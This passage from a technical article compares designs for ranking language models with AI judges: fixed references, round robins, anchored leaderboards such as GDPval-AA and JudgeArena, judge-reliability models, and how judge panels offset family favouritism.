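| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.778 | 0.791 | 0.843 | 0.817 |
| GPT-4o | 0.748 | 0.712 | 0.804 | 0.826 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.765 | 0.712 | 0.817 | 0.765 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.503 | 0.425 | 0.673 | 0.582 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.320 | 0.268 | 0.686 | 0.577 |

With the two strongest judges, the design makes little difference, and the fixed reference does better in two of the four comparisons. With the other three judges, scores are 0.05 to 0.11 lower when the reference is used, equivalent to four to eight of the 153 pairs. Replacing GPT-4 Turbo with GPT-4o mini lowers scores much more, by 0.17 in the round robin on Arena-Hard's prompts and 0.27 on AlpacaEval's. A better judge therefore helps more than a better design, at least when the reference is reasonable.

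Money saved on the judge can pay for more comparisons. Llama 3.1 70B in a round robin agrees with Arena as well as GPT-4 Turbo does with a fixed reference (both score 0.817 on Arena-Hard's prompts). The round robin needs nine times as many verdicts, but it would still cost about a tenth as much, because Gao and colleagues put the price of a million tokens at $0.05 for Llama and $5 for GPT-4 Turbo. Their figure for Llama covers only electricity, not hardware.

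The highest agreement with Arena came from grading answers individually instead of comparing them in pairs. Gao and colleagues had GPT-4o grade each answer from 0 to 9 and averaged the grades, which gave a tau of 0.869 on Arena-Hard's prompts. This method needs one judge call per answer, uses no reference, and cannot produce intransitive results. But with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, tau was only 0.477, compared with 0.817 when the same model compared pairs. Weaker judges often give nearly the same grade to every answer, while a direct comparison forces them to use small differences.

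These results cover a wide range of models, so the table can't show which design would best order several versions of the same model.

### A leaderboard with an anchor but no common opponent

GDPval-AA, a leaderboard run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, does not rank alignment methods, but it separates the roles of reference and judge, which AlpacaEval gives to one model. Agents produce files for 220 professional tasks, such as a stage plot for a touring band, and a judge compares two agents' files for the same task. The leaderboard has moved from one judge to a panel.

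In the first version, Gemini 3 Pro judged every match. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports early scores of 1428 for GPT-5.2 and 1399 for Claude Opus 4.5, so Google's judge did not put a Google model first. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, Artificial Analysis tested that judge for self-preference and, in June 2026, rescaled the scores so that human experts' work corresponded to about 1000.

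The current version (2.1) described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* draws one of three judges for each match (GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Opus 5). It first balances every model's opponents, tasks and judges, then concentrates on pairs of models with similar ratings. It sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score at 1600 and fits all other scores relative to it.

That model anchors the scale, but not every model is compared with it. The Bradley-Terry model depends only on differences between scores, so setting DeepSeek at 1000 would lower every score by 600 and change nothing else. If DeepSeek did unusually well against one style of work, matches between the other models would still provide most of the evidence about their order, whereas on AlpacaEval all the evidence comes from comparisons with the reference.

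The difference is clearest at the top of the ranking. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 1866, Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856. Based on the scores, Claude would beat DeepSeek on 82.2% of tasks and Kimi would beat DeepSeek on 81.4%. If DeepSeek were the only opponent, first and third place would be about two tasks apart out of 220. In a direct match, Claude should beat Kimi on 51.4% of tasks, a lead of about six tasks.

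Even that is too little to settle the order, since each of the three scores has a 95% interval of about 26 points either way. These intervals are for each model's distance from the anchor, DeepSeek, so part of their width comes from uncertainty about DeepSeek and cancels when two other models are compared. Fang and colleagues cite a finding that setting the average score to zero gives smaller errors than fixing one competitor's score.

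Matching models with similar ratings makes each verdict more useful. A match between equally rated models gives about 1.7 times as much information as one between models 266 points apart, the gap between Claude and DeepSeek. The drawback, as in Swim, is that a model's place comes to depend mainly on close matches.

### Placing a new model among Arena's models

JudgeArena uses neither a single reference nor a large tournament. It has a judge compare the new model's answers with those of various Arena models, then fits Bradley-Terry scores to the judge's verdicts and Arena's human votes together. The human votes establish how strong the Arena models are, so the judge only has to place the new model among them.

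To test how well a judge can replace human voters, the developers had Gemma 4 31B judge 2,000 comparisons covering 20 models. The resulting Elo scores differed from the human ones by an average of 54 points. A 54-point lead means a 58% chance of winning, so the method can place a model in the right region of the ranking but can't separate close competitors. Part of its accuracy came from having the judge score both answers from 0 to 10 and counting a larger gap as a more certain win.

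The developers also tested eight open models on several benchmarks, including Arena-Hard 2.0, which uses a fixed reference. The weakest five win between 0% and 4% of comparisons with that reference. In this case, using varied opponents solves the problem of win rates bunched near zero. The same five models have estimated Elo scores from 357 to 643, and EuroLLM 9B is clearly ahead of its 1.7B version (499 to 357).

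But the fixed reference is better at separating two versions of Olmo 3 7B, one of which was trained to reason before answering. On AlpacaEval they score 54% and 44%, and the 95% intervals do not overlap. Their estimated Elo scores are 886 and 854, with intervals that overlap widely. AlpacaEval's old reference is about as strong as these two models, so comparing them against it is an efficient way to tell them apart.

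### Estimating how reliable each judge is

When several judges take part, some verdicts deserve more trust than others. GDPval-AA uses Crowd-BT, a 2013 method designed for crowd workers who sometimes give the wrong label. If p is the Bradley-Terry probability that one answer is better, and η is the chance that the judge reports its preference correctly, then

P(judge prefers the answer) = η·p + (1 − η)·(1 − p).

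With η at 0.95, even a far better answer is expected to lose 5% of the time, so an occasional upset lowers a strong model's score less. Artificial Analysis estimates the quality value from past judgements and reports that the change moved the scores but largely preserved the order.

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, argue that language models rarely reverse their labels like careless workers. Instead, they differ in how well they detect small differences in quality. For judge k, their model is

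P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ_k(s_i − s_j))).

A judge with γ near zero picks almost at random, and a judge with a high γ favours the better model consistently. The fit estimates the scores and the γ values together, without human labels. In simulations built on this model, the intervals from ordinary Bradley-Terry narrowed around biased scores as data accumulated.

On early Arena data with 10 judges and 20 models, the method raised the Spearman correlation with the human ranking from 0.970 to 0.996. Xu and colleagues emphasise that the method also moved GPT-4 from third place to first. This move is weak evidence on its own, because GPT-4 leads Claude-v1 by only 0.728 to 0.725 and both intervals are more than 0.4 wide.

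They also report that the intervals became 5.4% narrower on average. But the distance between the highest and lowest model scores fell by about a third, from 1.93 to 1.31, so the intervals became wider relative to that range.

Another test mixed two good judges with six weaker ones. Weighting the judges raised the correlation with a reference ranking from 0.83 to 0.92. However, the reference ranking came from applying the paper's own method to the full data, so the increase is only weak evidence of agreement with people.

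γ measures how consistently a judge follows the ranking that the judges jointly produce, so related judges with the same bias will raise each other's γ. Of the eight judges, the two with the highest values were Kimi K2 Thinking Turbo (3.5) and Moonshot v1 128k (2.9), both from Moonshot AI. They may be the best judges, as the researchers had assumed in advance, but a shared bias could also explain their high values. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats judges' errors as independent, and they leave shared biases to future work.

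Neither formula has a term for favouritism. If one judge prefers outputs from its own model family, the fit can only reduce that judge's weight on every pair, even where there is no reason to expect bias. If most of the judges share a preference, a neutral judge looks unreliable. *Who can we trust?* (2026), which applies a similar method to summaries and other short texts, also tests a version that calibrates each judge against human judgements. This version can detect a shared error, but it needs the human labels that these methods are meant to replace.

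### What a panel of judge families evens out

A panel spreads favouritism over several developers. Suppose each judge adds 0.2 in log-odds to its own family's answers, about the size of the bonus in the four-family experiment. The table gives the resulting lead, in Elo points, for the first of two equally good models. The panel has one GPT, one Gemini and one Claude judge, and one judge chosen at random decides each match.

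| Match | GPT judge alone | Panel |
|---|---|---|
| GPT model v Claude model | 35 | 0 |
| GPT model v Kimi model | 35 | 12 |
| Claude model v Kimi model | 0 | 12 |
| Kimi model v Muse model | 0 | 0 |

The bonuses cancel among the three families on the panel, but a model from any other family is 12 points behind all of them. A single GPT judge would put Kimi at a disadvantage only to GPT, while the panel also puts it at a disadvantage to Claude.

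Twelve points would matter on GDPval-AA, where Muse and Kimi are only 9 and 10 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and neither developer has a judge on the panel. That figure is only an illustration, because nobody has published the size of any family bonus on that leaderboard. Artificial Analysis found minimal family preference on a legal benchmark with a different panel. But the judges there checked single requirements, and Pombal and colleagues found much less self-preference in that format than in direct comparisons.

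The balance also depends on every judge having the same weight. GDPval-AA sends tasks with audio or video to Gemini 3.8 Flash alone, so any preference it has for Google's models would count in full on those tasks. Weighting judges by reliability can also upset the balance. If a GPT judge gets half the weight and the other two get a quarter each, a GPT model regains a lead of about 9 points over a Claude model.

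Having all three judges vote on every match reduces noise, but it triples the number of judge calls and doesn't remove the bonus from one judge's bias. When the models are close and the judges' errors are independent, a majority vote magnifies that bias and real differences in quality by the same factor.

A leaderboard could instead exclude any judge related to either model in a match. Under the simple model, this removes the family bonus completely, even for models outside the panel. However, judges with different preferences would then score different pairs. For example, a Claude judge would never score Claude models, so if that judge gave more weight to accuracy than the others, Claude models would be held to a more lenient standard than other models.

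When the models being ranked are copies of one base model, a panel of judges is mainly useful if one copy was trained on a judge's outputs, because that judge then gives only some of the verdicts. A panel can't correct for a preference that all the judges share, such as one for long answers.

### Choosing a design

The last column again assumes 20 models, 805 prompts and one answer order.

| Design | Saturation | Intransitivity | Judge bias | Verdicts |
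|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed reference | Severe if the reference is much stronger or weaker than the models | One opponent decides the order | Remains | 15,295 |
| Twenty frozen anchors | Small if the anchors cover the range of models | Averaged over the anchors; new entries have no effect | Remains | 322,000, plus the anchors' own matches |
| Full round robin | Small | Averaged over the pool, so new entries can change the order | Remains | 152,950 |
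| Logarithmic tournament | Small, since most opponents are close | A few close opponents decide each place | Remains | 52,325 |
| Sampled pairs with Bradley-Terry scores | Small | Depends on who meets whom | Remains | Flexible; 15,295 give half the variance of a fixed reference |
| Direct comparison of two models | None | Cannot arise | Remains, but largely cancels if both have the same relation to the judge | 805 |

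No choice of pairings removes judge bias, which is why a panel or an unrelated judge has to accompany any of these designs.

The best design for comparing two near-identical models, such as a new alignment method and the existing one, is to judge their answers directly against each other. Comparing each model with a reference takes twice as many prompts to detect the same gap, even when the reference is evenly matched with them, and each prompt needs two verdicts instead of one. A direct comparison therefore needs a quarter of the verdicts, and even fewer if the reference is much stronger. It also avoids assuming that results against a reference such as GPT-4 Turbo predict how the two methods compare with each other.

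The judge should see each pair of answers in both orders and should not have supplied training data for either method. A second judge from another model family can show whether the result depends on the choice of judge. The comparison should also include several training runs of each method, because a difference between two trained models may come from variation between runs rather than from the methods.

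Direct comparison doesn't make a tiny difference easy to detect. CPO scores 25.15% on AlpacaEval 2 and DPO scores 24.60%, which implies that CPO would win about 50.7% of direct comparisons. Detecting that difference with 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level would take roughly 36,000 prompts, even without ties. With 805 prompts, the 95% interval extends about 3.5 points either side of the measured win rate, so a paper with a result like this can report the rate and its interval but can't establish which method is better.
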